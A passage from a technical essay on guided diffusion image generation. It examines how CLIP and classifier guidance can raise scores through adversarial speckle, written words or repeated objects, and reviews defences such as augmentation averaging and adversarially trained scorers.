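| Selected by CLIP | 1.0 | 89% | 71% |
| As they came | 0.85 | 84% | 80% |
| Selected by CLIP | 0.85 | 87% | 69% |

Using CLIP to select DALL-E's images made them considerably more competitive on caption match but hardly changed their results on photorealism. CLIP guidance showed the same pattern compared with unguided sampling. This is probably because CLIP's similarity score reflects a lot about a picture's subject and little about its realism.

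Adversarial gradients could explain why people found that classifier-free guidance matched the captions better while CLIP score favoured CLIP guidance. CLIP is vulnerable to them. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) reports that changes of at most 2/255 per pixel value gave even pure noise a higher CLIP score than properly edited images. But GLIDE used different networks for guidance and scoring, so any adversarial effect had to transfer from one to the other.

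A weak CLIP guide could explain the human ratings. GLIDE's noised CLIP worked on 64-pixel images, where a detail that decides whether a picture fits its caption may cover only a few pixels. Classifier-free guidance used the diffusion model itself, whose text encoder alone had about 1.2 billion parameters. Nichol and colleagues list using the same model for guidance as an advantage, since a separate classifier is sometimes smaller and has learned less. But a weak guide alone would not produce a high CLIP score.

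Overlapping training data could explain the high score. Half of the noised CLIP's training data was also used to train the judge, and the two networks had the same training objective. They probably learned to score images in many of the same ways, including some that don't match human preferences. If both gave high similarity to pictures crowded with objects from the caption, guidance would raise the judge's score by crowding the picture. The change would be easy to see. Unlike with an adversarial change, a smoother scorer would not help, but a judge trained on other data might.

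Some of the disagreement between the automatic and human tests may also come from their different conditions. CLIP score was computed on images 64 pixels wide, whereas people saw 256-pixel versions after GLIDE's upsampler had added detail. The automatic test compared the methods at equal FID, and the human test compared them at the guidance scales people liked best.

A better experiment would have human raters, the CLIP judge and an image–text model trained on unrelated data all score the same images, before and after a slight blur. If the extra CLIP score came from fine adversarial patterns, much of it should disappear after blurring. If it came from preferences that the guide and judge share, the advantage should remain after blurring but be smaller in the unrelated model's scores.

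### Oversaturation at high guidance scales

At high scales, classifier-free guidance makes colours too intense and images look unnatural. Ho and Salimans noticed saturated colours at $w=3$, and the problem persists in later models. Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, address it in Stable Diffusion 2.1, XL, 3.0 and 3.5. They attribute it to redundant information that builds up in the image's low frequencies (its broad areas of colour and brightness) over the sampling steps.

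The snowy-field example shows how extrapolation could contribute. At a scale of 7.5, the same two estimates of 0.5 and 0.7 would give 2.0, twice the maximum pixel value. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction, recommends limiting extreme values in the clean-image estimate, with a separate limit for each image. It also suggests rescaling the guidance term so that its overall size matches that of the prediction without the caption.

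Reducing guidance at the start and end of sampling can also help. Pokle and colleagues measured this on MS-COCO with a model of about 1 billion parameters. They used Ho and Salimans' convention for the guidance scale $w$ and replaced the empty caption with a list of unwanted qualities such as "blurry". Without guidance, FID was 24.3 and the plain CLIP cosine was 0.279. A constant $w$ of 7.5 raised the cosine to 0.306 but worsened FID to 31.1. A $w$ of 15 applied only during the middle 80% of sampling gave a cosine of 0.304 and an FID of 24.95, which kept over 90% of the gain in CLIP score and avoided about 90% of the increase in FID.

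*Guidance Matters* (2026) reports that several widely used scorers, including models trained to predict human preferences, are biased towards images made with strong classifier-free guidance. In one example, Stable Diffusion XL generated "An astronaut riding a horse" at scales from 5.5 to 20. The preference score rose from 31.45 to 32.60, although image quality had started to decline. The sampler never used a gradient from that scorer, so a high learned score for a worse image is not enough to show that guidance found adversarial examples, in GLIDE or elsewhere.

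### Combining the two kinds of guidance

If a high classifier-free scale spoils the colours, a CLIP gradient might improve the match to the prompt without raising the scale further. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *UPainting*, tried this at Baidu. Their model adds both corrections to the same predicted noise:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big] - s_{\text{CLIP}}\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\big(f(\tilde x)\cdot g(c)\big)$$

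Here $\tilde x$ is the same blend of noisy image and clean-image estimate that Crowson's notebook used, so Li and colleagues could use public CLIP models without retraining them. They averaged the gradients of three such models, set $s$ to 8 and $s_{\text{CLIP}}$ to 10, and left out the CLIP gradient for the first 10 of 50 steps. Leaving it out for a few early steps improved the images, but leaving it out for too many worsened both their quality and their match to the prompt.

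They concluded that the combination produces much better images. UPainting's FID on MS-COCO was 8.34, compared with 14.24 for Stable Diffusion and 12.24 for GLIDE. Two raters also compared images for 200 prompts and preferred UPainting to both Stable Diffusion and Disco Diffusion. On simple scenes, it beat Disco Diffusion for more than 90% of the prompts.

These comparisons are weak evidence about the CLIP gradient, because UPainting was a different diffusion model with its own text encoder and about a billion training pairs. In the same table, Google's Imagen had a better FID, 7.27, without CLIP guidance. Li and colleagues varied the CLIP weight within their own model, using 3,000 MS-COCO prompts, but they judged those images by FID and CLIPScore, and CLIPScore is likely to be biased towards images that CLIP helped to make. The human raters saw UPainting images only from the complete system,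 so we can't tell from their votes whether the CLIP gradient improved it.

The CLIP gradient might also have acted partly as extra classifier-free guidance. *Guidance Matters* provides a way to check this for any guidance method. Write $\Delta=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)$ for the classifier-free direction and $\hat\epsilon$ for the method's final noise prediction. The part of the method's correction that lies along $\Delta$ corresponds to an effective classifier-free scale of

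$$s_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\hat\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big)\cdot\Delta}{\|\Delta\|^2}$$

The fair baseline is ordinary classifier-free guidance at this scale, averaged over the sampling steps. When *Guidance Matters* compared eight recent guidance methods this way, they lost much of their apparent advantage. For UPainting, the same calculation would separate the part of the CLIP gradient that merely raises $s$ above 8 from the part that only CLIP supplies. Human raters could then judge whether the second part improves the pictures.

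## How guidance raises the score without improving the image

Guidance can raise the score without improving the image in three ways. It can add faint patterns that affect the scorer but people hardly notice. It can add visible things that score well in place of what the prompt describes, such as the prompt's words written out. It can also change the image so much that the diffusion model can't repair the damage. GLIDE's human raters disagreed with the CLIP score, and any of these could have contributed.

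### Why pixel gradients favour faint patterns

Take a scorer that is just a weighted sum of pixel values, and a 64 by 64 colour image, which has 12,288 of them. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Now shift each value by 0.01, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score rises by

$$12{,}288 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 1.23$$

If pixel values run from −1 to 1, each shift is about one brightness level out of 256, too small to see. Shifts of the same size in random directions would typically change the score by only about 0.01. These numbers illustrate the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues.

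Drawing an object raises this score much less efficiently. Suppose guidance paints an object 16 pixels square, which covers 768 values, and shifts each of them by 0.5. The object has to be recognizable, so its shifts can't match the weights value by value. If 60% of the shifts raise the score and 40% lower it, the net gain is $768\times0.2\times0.5\times0.01$, or 0.77. The object raises the score less than the speckle does and moves the image 12.5 times as far, so the speckle gains 20 times as much per unit of distance. A gradient points in the direction of greatest gain per unit of distance, so following it adds speckle.

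A cosine can't exceed 1, so it can't rise by 1.23 from 0.25, and CLIP is not linear. The example explains only why a gradient tends to point toward speckle. Experiments are needed to find how much the score of a real CLIP model can rise.

### How much the diffusion model removes

Photographs seldom contain this kind of speckle, so a diffusion model assigns it low probability and pushes against it. But this push only balances the scorer's, so some speckle remains. Suppose real images vary along the speckle's direction like a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, in the units of distance used above. As in the earlier one-dimensional example, guidance moves the mean of a Gaussian by the scale $s$ times the variance times the slope. The slope here is 1.11, so the mean moves by $0.0111\,s$.

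A scale of 1 is equivalent to $s=100$ when the cosine is multiplied by CLIP's factor of 100. At $s=100$, the shift is 1.11, which is exactly the speckle in the example. It lies 11 standard deviations from a typical image, but a person still couldn't see it. A lower scale makes the speckle fainter, but no positive scale removes it.

During sampling, the diffusion model removes speckle much better at some noise levels than at others. With $v$ for the variance of real images along the speckle's direction (0.01 here), the clean-image estimate keeps this fraction of any speckle in the noisy image:

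$$\frac{\bar\alpha_t v}{\bar\alpha_t v + 1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

When the noise has a weight of 0.9, the estimate keeps 0.2% of the speckle. It keeps about half at a weight of 0.1 and 92% at 0.03. The diffusion model therefore removes nearly all the speckle that guidance adds early but keeps most of what guidance adds in the last few steps. But guidance moves the image least in those steps, which limits the harm.

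*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) suggests a geometric version of this explanation. Adversarial images often lie extremely close to natural ones. The diffusion model pushes the sample toward natural images, while the classifier pushes it toward the nearest region that it assigns to the target class. An image a tiny distance from a natural one can satisfy both. In one example that fits this hypothesis well, two images, one generated with a classifier's guidance and one without, look almost the same and differ only by a faint perturbation. Researchers have also used guidance deliberately to make images that fool classifiers.

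### Low loss on the wrong picture

Shen and colleagues analysed guidance on the clean-image estimate as an optimisation problem. Write $\ell_t$ for the scorer's loss at step $t$. Under their assumptions, a guided step multiplies the loss by at most $1-\kappa_1$. The denoising that follows may raise it again, by a factor of at most $1/(1-\kappa_2)$. Together these give

$$\ell_{t-1} \le \frac{1-\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_2}\,\ell_t$$

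so the loss keeps shrinking if $\kappa_2$ is smaller than $\kappa_1$. With invented values of 0.10 for $\kappa_1$ and 0.05 for $\kappa_2$, it falls by at least 5% per step and 93% over 50 steps.

The guarantee may be weak for real images, because $\kappa_1$ depends on how much the possible clean images vary in the direction where they vary least, and that variation could be close to zero. More importantly, the proof concerns only the loss, so it would hold even for a run that produced the wrong picture.

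Shen and colleagues found such a run when they guided an ImageNet diffusion model toward "indigo bird" with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on clean photographs. They recorded the loss at every step and, for comparison, computed it on 100 real photographs of indigo birds. The loss oscillated in the early, noisy steps and then dropped quickly. It reached a low level both in a run they counted as a success and in one they counted as a failure, which they attribute to adversarial gradients. We can't tell from single examples how often this happens, but they show that a low loss doesn't prove the picture is correct.

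They also removed the diffusion model to see what images classifier gradients produce on their own. Starting from a random background, they took 1,000 gradient steps toward the class "cock" and, in a separate run, toward "goldfinch". A classifier trained on noisy images produced pictures that resembled the birds, and one trained to resist adversarial examples produced more vivid ones. The ordinary ResNet-50 produced nothing recognisable.

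This comparison supports the earlier proof that averaging over noise makes a scorer smoother, but it rests on two categories judged by eye. The noise-trained classifier may also have benefited from taking the noise level as an input. Shen and colleagues lowered that level at every step, so the classifier could respond to broad shapes first and details later. The ordinary classifier has no such input and behaved the same way throughout.

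### One image that matches many captions

In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) measured how far CLIP's score can rise above what real pictures get. They ran three searches for a single image that would match the titles of ten famous paintings, and each search tried to raise the lowest of the ten similarities. The first started from random values and could change every pixel freely. The second started from an existing picture and could change each pixel value by at most 15 brightness levels. The third used no gradients and considered only images that Stable Diffusion's decoder could produce.

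They then made similar images for 25 ImageNet categories and counted how many real photographs of each category scored lower than these images on similarity to the category's label. The last column of the table gives the same count for the other 975 categories, which the search had not used.

| Image | Cosine with the ten titles | Photographs outscored, 25 target categories | Photographs outscored, other categories |
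|---|---|---|---|
| The painting itself | 0.27–0.33 | – | – |
| Free search | 0.54–0.55 | 99.92% | 87.3% |
| Altered picture | 0.45–0.49 | 99.76% | 88.6% |
| Decoder search | 0.32–0.38 | 97.92% | 74.0% |

The freely optimised image was unrecognisable, yet CLIP gave it a much higher similarity to "Mona Lisa" than it gave the painting itself. Restricting the search to the decoder's outputs removed most of this excess similarity. Some of the reduction may come from the decoder acting as a prior, and some from searching without gradients. The image from the restricted search still outscored nearly all the real photographs of its target categories.

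Freiberger and colleagues trace this to the "modality gap". CLIP places image vectors and text vectors in different regions of its vector space, so even a good match gets a cosine of only about 0.3. That leaves room for an image unlike any in the training data to lie closer to the text. The geometry makes it easy to approach many texts at once. If $n$ text vectors all have a cosine of $\rho$ with each other, the direction midway between them has a cosine with each of

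$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

For ten texts with a mutual cosine of only 0.2, this is 0.53.

To test whether the gap between image vectors and text vectors explains the weakness, Freiberger and colleagues moved the two sets toward each other, each by a quarter of the average gap. The freely optimised image then outscored only 3.2% of the photographs, down from 99.92%. A new image optimised against the adjusted model still outscored 63.2%, so the gap accounts for only part of the problem. Freiberger and colleagues also found the same weakness in two newer image–text models, SigLIP and BLIP.

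CLIP guidance drops the softmax term for competing captions, so it follows even pixel changes that bring an image closer to every caption. The results for the other 975 categories suggest that such changes exist. Freiberger and colleagues attribute those results to categories with related meanings, and a further test supports this explanation. For example, an image optimised for half of the terms for dogs scored almost as well on the other half. A direction shared by all captions could produce the same pattern, and both explanations could be true.

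### Recognisable images from CLIP alone

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) provides evidence that CLIP's pixel gradients contain considerable information about what things look like. Fort and Whitaker made recognisable pictures of volcanic eruptions, Cambridge on a winter night and national flags by optimising images against CLIP, without an image generator.

When they optimised the pixels directly, they got the usual noise-like pattern. Random shifts, added noise and an average over three CLIP models produced some structure. Natural-looking pictures appeared when they also wrote the image as a sum of layers at many resolutions, from a single pixel to 224 by 224, and optimised all the layers together:

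$$I = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_r \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

Here $P_r$ is the layer with $r$ by $r$ pixels, and the tanh function keeps the result within the permitted range of brightness.

Optimising in layers weakens the gradient's push toward speckle relative to broad shapes, but doesn't rule speckle out, because the finest layer can still represent it. Suppose resizing copies each value of the 7 by 7 layer into a block of 32 by 32 pixels. The gradient for that value is the sum of the gradients for its 1,024 pixels. If those gradients are equal, the sum is 1,024 times as large as each one, and the whole block becomes lighter or darker. If half are positive and half are negative, they roughly cancel. Broad shapes therefore get large pushes from the coarse layers, while speckle gets a push only from the finest ones. In the linear example, the calculation favoured speckle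 because it measured distance pixel by pixel, and optimising in layers amounts to measuring distance differently.

Fort and Whitaker say they have no complete theory of why the method works, and this calculation is at best part of one. Still, their results complicate the claim that CLIP's gradients are merely adversarial. The same three models and prompt can produce either noise or a picture of a volcano, depending on which variables the optimisation adjusts. A diffusion model may help in a similar way, since it also forms large shapes before details.

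The researchers' evidence is mostly sample pictures, without human ratings. Quality varied between runs and prompts, and some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. The pictures also reflect the researchers' choice of layers to suit the structure of natural images, not just CLIP's knowledge.

### Written words and loose associations

An optimised image can be recognisable and still not show what was wanted. Fort and Whitaker had to keep the subject's name from appearing as writing in the image, so they added the negative prompt "Optical Character Recognition", a text whose similarity to the image the optimisation lowers.

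Goh, Olah and colleagues had already found, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), that written words could override objects in CLIP's classifications. When they overlaid the word "iPod" eight times on a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave the label "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. If those figures come from a softmax with the usual factor of 100, the image's cosine similarities to the two labels differed by only about 0.06. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Multimodal neurons*, adds that handwritten notes in photographs often fool the model too, and that a string of dollar signs made it classify a dog as a piggy bank.

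Some single units inside CLIP respond to an idea in several forms. One responds to spiders, to the comic-book hero Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". This helps CLIP match web images to their captions, because many of those images contain the caption's words. But it also lets guidance raise the score by writing the word in the image instead of drawing the thing. A diffusion model trained on photographs with little text would probably be less prone to this than one trained on posters and memes.

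Units also respond to things that often accompany an idea. A "morning" unit, for example, responds to pictures of breakfast. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) studied how such associations affect an image. They inverted CLIP by optimising an image from random noise until its vector was close to a prompt's. Like Fort and Whitaker, they used random distortions, but they raised the resolution in stages from 64 to 224 pixels instead of optimising all resolutions together. They also penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels.

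Many of the resulting pictures fit their prompts, including a panda as a mad scientist mixing chemicals. Others went wrong in informative ways:

- "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced a big kitten chasing a small dog. The picture contains everything in the prompt but attaches the sizes to the wrong animals.
- "A successful student in university" produced 100 pictures, of which a second CLIP model classified 98 as men.
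- "A beautiful landscape" produced images that a safety filter flagged as explicit in three separate attempts.

The landscape case is the strangest. The words closest to the prompt in CLIP's vector space were harmless, such as "scenic" and "mountains", but the words closest to the finished image were mostly insults and sexual slang. So an image can move closer to its prompt and to unrelated text at the same time, as also happens with the images that match many captions.

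These associations vary with the training data. For one actress's name, the filter flagged 94 of 100 images made with OpenAI's CLIP, but 43 of 100 made with a similar model trained on a public dataset from LAION. Kazemi and colleagues caution that CLIP may not behave this way in other uses. In guided diffusion, the diffusion model would suppress many of these images, but it would be less likely to suppress a plausible picture of the wrong thing. For example, it would be more likely to suppress a kitten larger than a dog, which is unusual, than a male student.

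### Repeated objects and separate crops

Fort and Whitaker used another negative prompt, "multiple exposure", to keep several images from appearing on top of one another. For flags, they also added the positive prompt "cohesive single subject". CLIP is weak at counting, so a picture with three copies of the subject may score little or no lower in similarity than a picture with one.

Crowson's notebook probably makes repetition worse by scoring many crops separately. Each crop scores better if it contains the subject, wherever in the picture it comes from, and no term in the loss penalises extra copies of the subject. For example, if the prompt describes a dog in a field, half the crops might show the dog and have a cosine of 0.30, while the other half show only grass and have a cosine of 0.20. Adding a second dog to the grass, so that every crop shows a dog, raises them all to 0.30. With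 the default multiplier of 1,000, the average loss falls by 68, five times as much as it would if every crop's cosine rose from 0.25 to 0.26.

Part of an object can also raise the score. A crop filled with fur is closer to "a dog" than a crop of grass is, so the loss favors fragments and textures spread across the picture. This may explain the patches of unwanted texture that Crowson and colleagues saw in VQGAN-CLIP, which also scores many crops. Disco Diffusion's whole-frame crops should reduce this effect, because they let CLIP score the whole composition while the layout is forming.

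The arithmetic supports the crop explanation more strongly than the experiments do. Fort and Whitaker did not attribute the stacked images to cropping, although their random shifts amount to scoring 224-pixel windows of a 336-pixel canvas, each covering 44% of its area. A direct test would keep the prompt, the scale and the starting noise fixed, vary the crop size, and count the objects in each image.

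### Steps too large for the diffusion model to correct

Guidance can ruin the picture even when the scorer is accurate, because a large guidance scale can overshoot the region of high similarity, as in the one-dimensional example. Bansal and colleagues saw a similar problem in practice, with instability under strong guidance. Collins and colleagues suspect that guidance pushes a sample away from natural images when sampling starts too far from any natural image that would satisfy the classifier.

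When guidance raises the score without improving the image, the visible sign is probably a distorted object, but other failures can look the same. When Shen and colleagues guided an ImageNet diffusion model with CLIP, Universal Guidance and FreeDoM sometimes produced "poorly shaped objects". They thought adversarial gradients were the likely cause. Their own method avoided the problem, and they credit its random augmentation, which applies small changes to the image before scoring it. But their method, which builds on FreeDoM, also chose its step sizes differently, so the comparison can't show whether the distorted objects came from a bad gradient or from steps that were too long.

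Taking more and smaller steps at the same guidance scale would help to separate overshooting from exploitation of the scorer. Distortion caused by overshooting should shrink, but speckle, written words and extra dogs should remain, because the scorer gives them a high score whatever the step size. The score during sampling is another clue, since overshooting can make it fall or swing up and down, whereas an image that exploits the scorer keeps a high score to the end.

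## Ways to make the scorer harder to exploit

Speckle raises a CLIP score because each pixel lines up with the network's weights, and shifting the image by a pixel or two can break that alignment. A drawn object still raises the score after such a shift, and the easiest remedy relies on this difference. Other remedies retrain the scorer or keep the image closer to images that are likely under the diffusion model.

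### Averaging over random transformations

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *FuseDream*, used CLIP to adjust the input of BigGAN, as Big Sleep had done, but replaced the similarity with an average:

$$r_{\text{aug}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_A\big[f(A(x))\cdot g(c)\big]$$

Here $A$ is a random transformation that recolours, shifts or resizes the image, or blanks out a patch. Crowson's method already did this kind of averaging, using random crops.

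A small test shows why the average was needed. Starting from a picture of a dog, they optimised BigGAN's input for "A photo of a cat". With plain CLIP, the score rose, but the picture stayed a dog with slightly different colours. With the average, the dog soon became a white cat. Raising the averaged score also raised the plain one by a similar amount, but the reverse did not hold. Every picture in this test came from BigGAN, so restricting the search to a generator's outputs did not prevent plain CLIP from giving a higher score to a picture of the wrong animal.

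Liu, Gong and colleagues argue that when CLIP scores several transformed copies of an image, a deceptive pattern has to work on most of them at once. The transformations should do little harm to the image's meaning, since CLIP's training images already varied in colour, position and viewpoint.

Another test used 30,000 images generated from MS-COCO captions. CLIP and an older retrieval model each had to pick every image's caption from a list of 100. Several earlier generators had been trained with the older model.

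| Images | CLIP | Older model |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.84% | 68.58% |
| DM-GAN, trained with the older model | 65.45% | 91.87% |
| Big Sleep, optimised with CLIP | 91.89% | 28.75% |
| FuseDream, optimised with averaged CLIP | 98.46% | 66.06% |

Each generator outscores real photographs on the model that helped make its images and scores below them on the other. FuseDream scores within 3 points of the photographs on the older model, while Big Sleep scores 40 points below them, so FuseDream's images evidently show much more of what the captions describe. Averaging may not explain all of this improvement, because FuseDream also began from the ten best of 10,000 random starting points. CLIP still matched FuseDream's images to captions more easily than it matched real photographs, which suggests that some exploitation remained.

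The earlier speckle example gives a rough estimate of how many transformed copies to average. In that example, speckle raised the score 20 times as much per unit of distance as drawing an object did. Suppose each transformation lines the pixels up with an unrelated set of weights. Averaging $K$ gradients then shrinks the speckle part by a factor of $\sqrt K$, while the object keeps its full effect because it scores equally well in every copy. With ten copies, speckle is still about six times as efficient, and the two become equal only at 400 copies. Using new transformations at every step helps, because the push toward the object adds up over the steps while the speckle keeps changing. Fifty steps of ten copies use 500 in total, more than the 400 needed. These figures are optimistic, because the weights at neighbouring pixels of a real network are related.

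*Blended Diffusion for Text Driven Editing of Natural Images* (Avrahami, 2022) uses CLIP-guided diffusion to edit part of a photograph, and reports that augmenting the image at each diffusion step reduces adversarial results. Each step also blends the guided image with a noised copy of the original to preserve the rest of the photograph.

### The algorithm of Shen and colleagues

Shen and colleagues apply the average to training-free guidance in general. At each step, the sampler takes an ordinary noise-free step to $x_{t-1}$, forms the clean-image estimate $\hat x_0$, and makes $K$ transformed copies of it. It then averages the gradients of the scorer's loss over the copies and moves against the average:

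$$g_t = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell\big(f(A_k(\hat x_0)),c\big), \qquad x_{t-1}\leftarrow x_{t-1}-\eta\,g_t$$

where $\eta$ sets the step length. They used $K=10$.

Adding Gaussian noise to the copies would follow more directly from their proof that noise makes a loss smoother. But an image has so many pixel values that a good average would take an impractical number of noisy copies. Shifts and recolourings vary in far fewer ways, so a few copies cover more of the possibilities.

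They support this with a second smoothness result. If $\ell$ never exceeds $C$ in size, and a random change with density $p$ is added to the image, the averaged loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most

$$C\int\|\nabla p(\epsilon)\|\,d\epsilon$$

This guarantee is weak. For Gaussian noise on GLIDE's 12,288 pixel values, the formula gives about $111\,C/\sigma$, while the earlier proof gives $0.80\,C/\sigma$. The formula also applies only to changes that are *added* to the image and drawn from a smooth distribution. Ten shifts and recolourings do not meet these conditions, and the average of ten jagged functions can still be jagged. The case for augmentation therefore depends on experiments.

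The test of drawing birds from classifier gradients alone was repeated with ten transformations. This time the ordinary ResNet-50, which had failed before, began to produce the bird's colours and shape.

The main comparison used prompts from *FuseDream* and a diffusion model trained on ImageNet without labels. CLIP-B/16 guided the images, and CLIP-L/14, a larger model from the same family, scored them. The comparison included Universal Guidance, FreeDoM and two other methods. Loss-Guided Diffusion with Monte Carlo (LGD-MC) adds Gaussian noise to ten copies of the clean-image estimate. Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion (MPGD) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, to keep the image plausible. The table also gives results for text-guided faces, where distance is measured between CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt.

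| Method | ImageNet, CLIP score | Faces, distance from text | Faces, FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGD-MC | 24.3 | 11.84 | 41.74 |
| MPGD | 25.1 | 10.78 | 42.45 |
| Universal Guidance | 25.7 | 12.08 | 44.27 |
| FreeDoM | 25.9 | 11.17 | 46.13 |
| Shen and colleagues | 27.7 | 10.72 | 41.25 |

On ImageNet, the method leads by 1.8 points, or 0.018 in cosine similarity if the scores use the usual factor of 100. On faces, the best competing method on each measure scores almost the same. The gains on faces were larger when other networks guided the generation. With outlines of facial regions, the method's FID was 33.31, against 38.65 for the next best method, and with sketches it was 41.26 against 47.20.

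How much of this comes from augmentation is unclear, because their method also changes the step size. It takes FreeDoM and replaces its steps with

$$\eta\,\frac{\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|}{\|g_t\|^2}\,g_t$$

so that a weak gradient produces a longer step. That change matters by itself. In an example where unguided faces mostly looked right, FreeDoM could not turn them left in 50 steps, and the new step size could. In a test on human motion, Shen and colleagues left augmentation out, because no neural network computed the loss, and still beat FreeDoM and LGD-MC on reaching a target and avoiding obstacles. The ImageNet comparison has no row with augmentation alone.

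Another weakness is that Shen and colleagues evaluated the images with a CLIP model similar to the one that guided generation. They chose a different model to reduce the risk of rewarding adversarial images, which is better than reusing the same one. But the two models have similar training data and objectives, as in GLIDE's tests, so the evaluation is not an independent check. Human ratings of the same images would be stronger evidence.

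Augmentation adds little computing time because CLIP is small next to the diffusion network. On an A100 graphics card, a guided step took 0.541 seconds without augmentation, 0.571 seconds with ten transformations (less than 6% more), and 0.625 seconds with thirty.

Augmentation has no obvious effect on visible exploits, because the word "iPod" is still legible and a second dog is still recognisable after a shift or a change of colour. Shen and colleagues conclude that completely removing adversarial gradients requires training.

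### Training the scorer on attacks

Adversarial training shows a classifier altered images while it learns. For each training image, an attack looks for the small change $\delta$ that does the most damage, and the weights $\phi$ are then adjusted to reduce the loss on the altered image:

$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(h_\phi(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

Ordinary training barely constrains the classifier's gradient with respect to the image. A ripple 0.001 high in the classifier's output changes each prediction by at most 0.001, but its slope can be 100 if it repeats fast enough. Guidance would follow that slope, even though measuring the classifier's accuracy would not reveal the ripple. Adversarial training penalises such ripples because an attack would follow them too.

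A linear scorer $w\cdot x$ shows what training on attacks favours. The worst change of length $\varepsilon$ points directly against the weights and lowers the score to

$$w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|$$

Training on attacked images therefore penalizes the length of the scorer's gradient, $\|w\|$. Weights that help only slightly, spread over thousands of pixels, increase the penalty more than they improve classification, so training favors weights on features that help a lot, such as a beak or a wing. This is one reason the gradients of a robust classifier tend to resemble the target, a property known as "perceptually aligned gradients". In 2019, Santurkar and colleagues used this property to generate, complete and sharpen images with robust classifiers.

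Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, used a robust classifier to guide diffusion. Guidance needs a classifier that handles noisy images and takes the noise level as an input, so they trained their own instead of using an existing robust one. They trained it on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, adding diffusion noise to each image and then attacking the noisy image. The attack could move the image a distance of at most 0.5, in up to seven gradient steps, and stopped as soon as the classifier made a mistake. Without that early stop, the combination of strong noise and a full attack could have been too difficult for the network at the start of training.

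They guided Dhariwal and Nichol's label-conditioned diffusion model separately with the robust classifier and the original one, using the best guidance scale found for each.

| Guidance | Scale | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.70 | 0.65 | 5.91 |
| Original classifier | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 2.97 |
| Robust classifier | 1 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 2.85 |

The robust classifier improved precision and slightly improved FID, but further reduced diversity. The best guidance scale was 1, which Kawar and colleagues regard as agreeing with theory. This is doubtful here because the diffusion model had already received the label, so under Bayes' rule no extra guidance is needed.

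The human test is more informative than the small change in FID. Raters saw 200 pairs of images, each pair made from the same label and starting noise, and chose the image that was more realistic and closer to its label. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier, 32.4% favoured the original, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, raters chose the robust classifier 55% of the time, a modest preference, and in a few cases the original produced better lighting, colour or focus.

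The main drawback is the computation needed for training. Seven attack steps plus the weight update can multiply the computation per image by eight. Kawar and colleagues trained their ImageNet classifier on two graphics cards, but CLIP models train on far more images.

Fine-tuning an existing model is more practical. In *CLIPAG* (2023), Ganz and Elad adversarially fine-tuned CLIP and found that its gradients became perceptually aligned, like those of robust classifiers. Replacing ordinary CLIP with this model improved several text-driven generation methods, and the model could also make images from text without any generator. However, recognisable pictures do not prove that a scorer is robust, because Fort and Whitaker obtained them from ordinary CLIP models by optimising in layers.

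A robust scorer also resists only the kind of change it was trained on. The 16-pixel object in the speckle example moved the image a distance of almost 14, far beyond the limit of 0.5 that Kawar and colleagues set for their attack. A written word or a wrong animal can move the image just as far past that limit.

### Holding the image near plausible ones

Another approach keeps the scorer unchanged and restricts how guidance can change the image. *Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion* (MPGD; He et al., 2023) takes the gradient with respect to the clean-image estimate instead of the noisy image. This avoids a backward pass through the diffusion network but loses the filtering that the covariance provides. MPGD compensates with an autoencoder, which reproduces image-like structure better than arbitrary pixel patterns.

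Shen and colleagues give an example of what happens without either safeguard. They used a motion model to generate a person walking to a given spot, with no autoencoder for motion available. The loss depended only on the final frame, so MPGD's gradient was zero for every other frame. Guidance strongly corrected the last position but not the walk leading up to it. In the other methods, the covariance spread the correction over the related frames.

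MPGD with its autoencoder did well on faces but came fourth of five on ImageNet, where it tended to leave out parts of the prompt. An autoencoder is also not a complete defence, because the decoder search by Freiberger and colleagues fooled CLIP using only images that Stable Diffusion's decoder can produce.

*End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (Wallace and colleagues, 2023) introduces DOODL, a method that scores the finished image instead of an estimate of the clean image. DOODL runs the whole sampling process, backpropagates from the score to the starting noise, adjusts the noise, and samples again. Storing every intermediate value would take too much memory, so DOODL uses a form of diffusion that can be run exactly in reverse and recomputes the values during backpropagation.

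Searching over the starting noise gives the scorer only images produced by ordinary denoising, never blurry averages. Each adjustment requires a full run of the sampler and a backward pass. The search can still settle on an image that the scorer rates too highly, as happened with BigGAN's dog, and can push the starting noise toward values that random sampling would almost never produce.

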